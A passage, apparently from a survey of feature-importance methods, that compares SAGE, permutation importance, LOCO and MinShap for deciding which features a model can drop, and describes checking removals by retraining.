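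A SAGE score is also the mean of a column of SHAP values that explain the loss instead of the prediction, with the signs kept as in AICO. Explaining every example separately is slow, so SAGE picks a random example and a random order of the features, adds the features one by one, and records each change in loss. It averages these changes over many draws. Covert and colleagues found that this took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than averaging separate explanations.

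Their main experiment tested whether the scores predict how well models perform with fewer features. They drew thousands of random subsets of features, retrained a model on each, and compared its performance with the total score of the features in the subset. The table shows the correlations. Ablation scores come from retraining without one feature, and "single-feature" scores come from models that use only one feature.

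| Dataset | SAGE | Permutation | Ablation | Single-feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Bike rentals | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Credit quality | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Breast cancer genes | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.04 | 0.87 |
| MNIST digits | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.45 | 0.49 |

SAGE was the best or nearly the best method on every dataset, but its lead over permutation importance was negligible. Ablation did badly on the images because removing a single pixel hardly affects a retrained model. The comparison didn't include mean absolute SHAP values, so it doesn't show that SAGE is better than them for choosing features.

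Covert and colleagues also retrained models on selected MNIST pixels. SAGE was best at finding the important pixels, but single-feature models were best at finding the unimportant ones, which is what matters when dropping features.

In another test, they corrupted one feature of the bank data, for example by recording the length of calls in seconds instead of minutes. The feature's SAGE score fell sharply from its value on clean data. A loss-based score is useful here because a corrupted feature can still strongly influence predictions.

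### Features that share information

A feature can have predictive value and still be unnecessary. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives the example of a chain from $x_1$ through $x_2$ and $x_3$ to the outcome, in which each variable equals the previous one plus independent noise. Once $x_3$ is known, $x_1$ and $x_2$ add no information about the outcome. The next table divides the reduction in squared error among the three features, using the best possible prediction for each group of features.

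| Feature | Shapley share | Increase in error if only this feature is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0.83 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 1.83 | 1 |

The loss-based score gives both $x_1$ and $x_2$ a positive share because they help when $x_3$ is absent. The best model outputs $x_3$ as its prediction, so ordinary marginal SHAP would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ zero. In this case, the mean absolute attribution is a better guide than the loss-based score to which features can be dropped.

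Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, found the same weakness in simulations with 18 features. SAGE did worse on chains like this one than every other method they tested. They conclude that Shapley shares of the loss can't identify which features are removable, but that LOCO, which compares the lowest achievable error with and without a feature, can in principle.

However, a LOCO score applies only to removing one feature at a time. If two features are exact copies, either can be dropped, but dropping both may ruin the model. In the simulations, LOCO gave features in near-identical pairs such low scores that they looked like noise.

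Mean absolute attributions have a similar problem. Suppose an important measurement has a score of 0.5, and someone adds nine copies of it to the data. If the retrained model relies equally on all ten versions, each scores 0.05. An analyst who drops everything below 0.1 would lose the measurement completely.

Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the average in Shapley's rule with the minimum. A feature then scores zero if it adds nothing to at least one group of other features. In the chain, only $x_3$ gets a positive score. The method assumes that a feature that adds nothing to one group also adds nothing to a larger group. This assumption fails if two features matter only through their product, since each is useless without the other. In Raskutti and colleagues' simulations, the method scored such features zero.

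A feature that only fits noise can still reduce the loss on the training data. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) ranks features by their Shapley share of this reduction, then tests the top ones for significance. The test accounts for the use of the same data to rank the features, and it is exact if the noise is normal, independent and of known variance. However, it concerns the loss on the training data, including a penalty for large coefficients, so a significant result doesn't guarantee better predictions on new examples.

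### Checking by retraining

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs a feature is to retrain without it and compare the two models' errors on new data. Low scores can help you decide which features to try removing first.

*TuneAhead* (2026) predicts how well a language model will perform after further training. It started with 57 features and removed one per round, either the feature with the lowest mean absolute SHAP value or one whose effect had the wrong direction. After each removal, it retrained the predictor and accepted the change only if the cross-validated error did not rise by more than a fixed tolerance. This left 24 features.

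Removing one feature per round also protects against the problem with copies. After one copy is removed, the retrained model relies more on the others, and their scores rise. When only one is left, removing it raises the error, so the check fails and the feature stays.

With thousands of features, this takes too long, so a quick first screen like the one in *ITU-DESC* is reasonable. That study used ensembles of decision trees, which may never split on many of the candidate features. A feature that appears in no split can't affect the predictions, and an analyst can confirm this by looking at the trees. *ITU-DESC* then compared the remaining features with shuffled copies of the original columns, repeated the selection with ten random seeds, and kept the features selected in at least eight of the ten runs.

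Repeated checks can also favour removals that happen to suit the validation data. The final comparison between the full and reduced models therefore needs examples that were not used to choose the removals.
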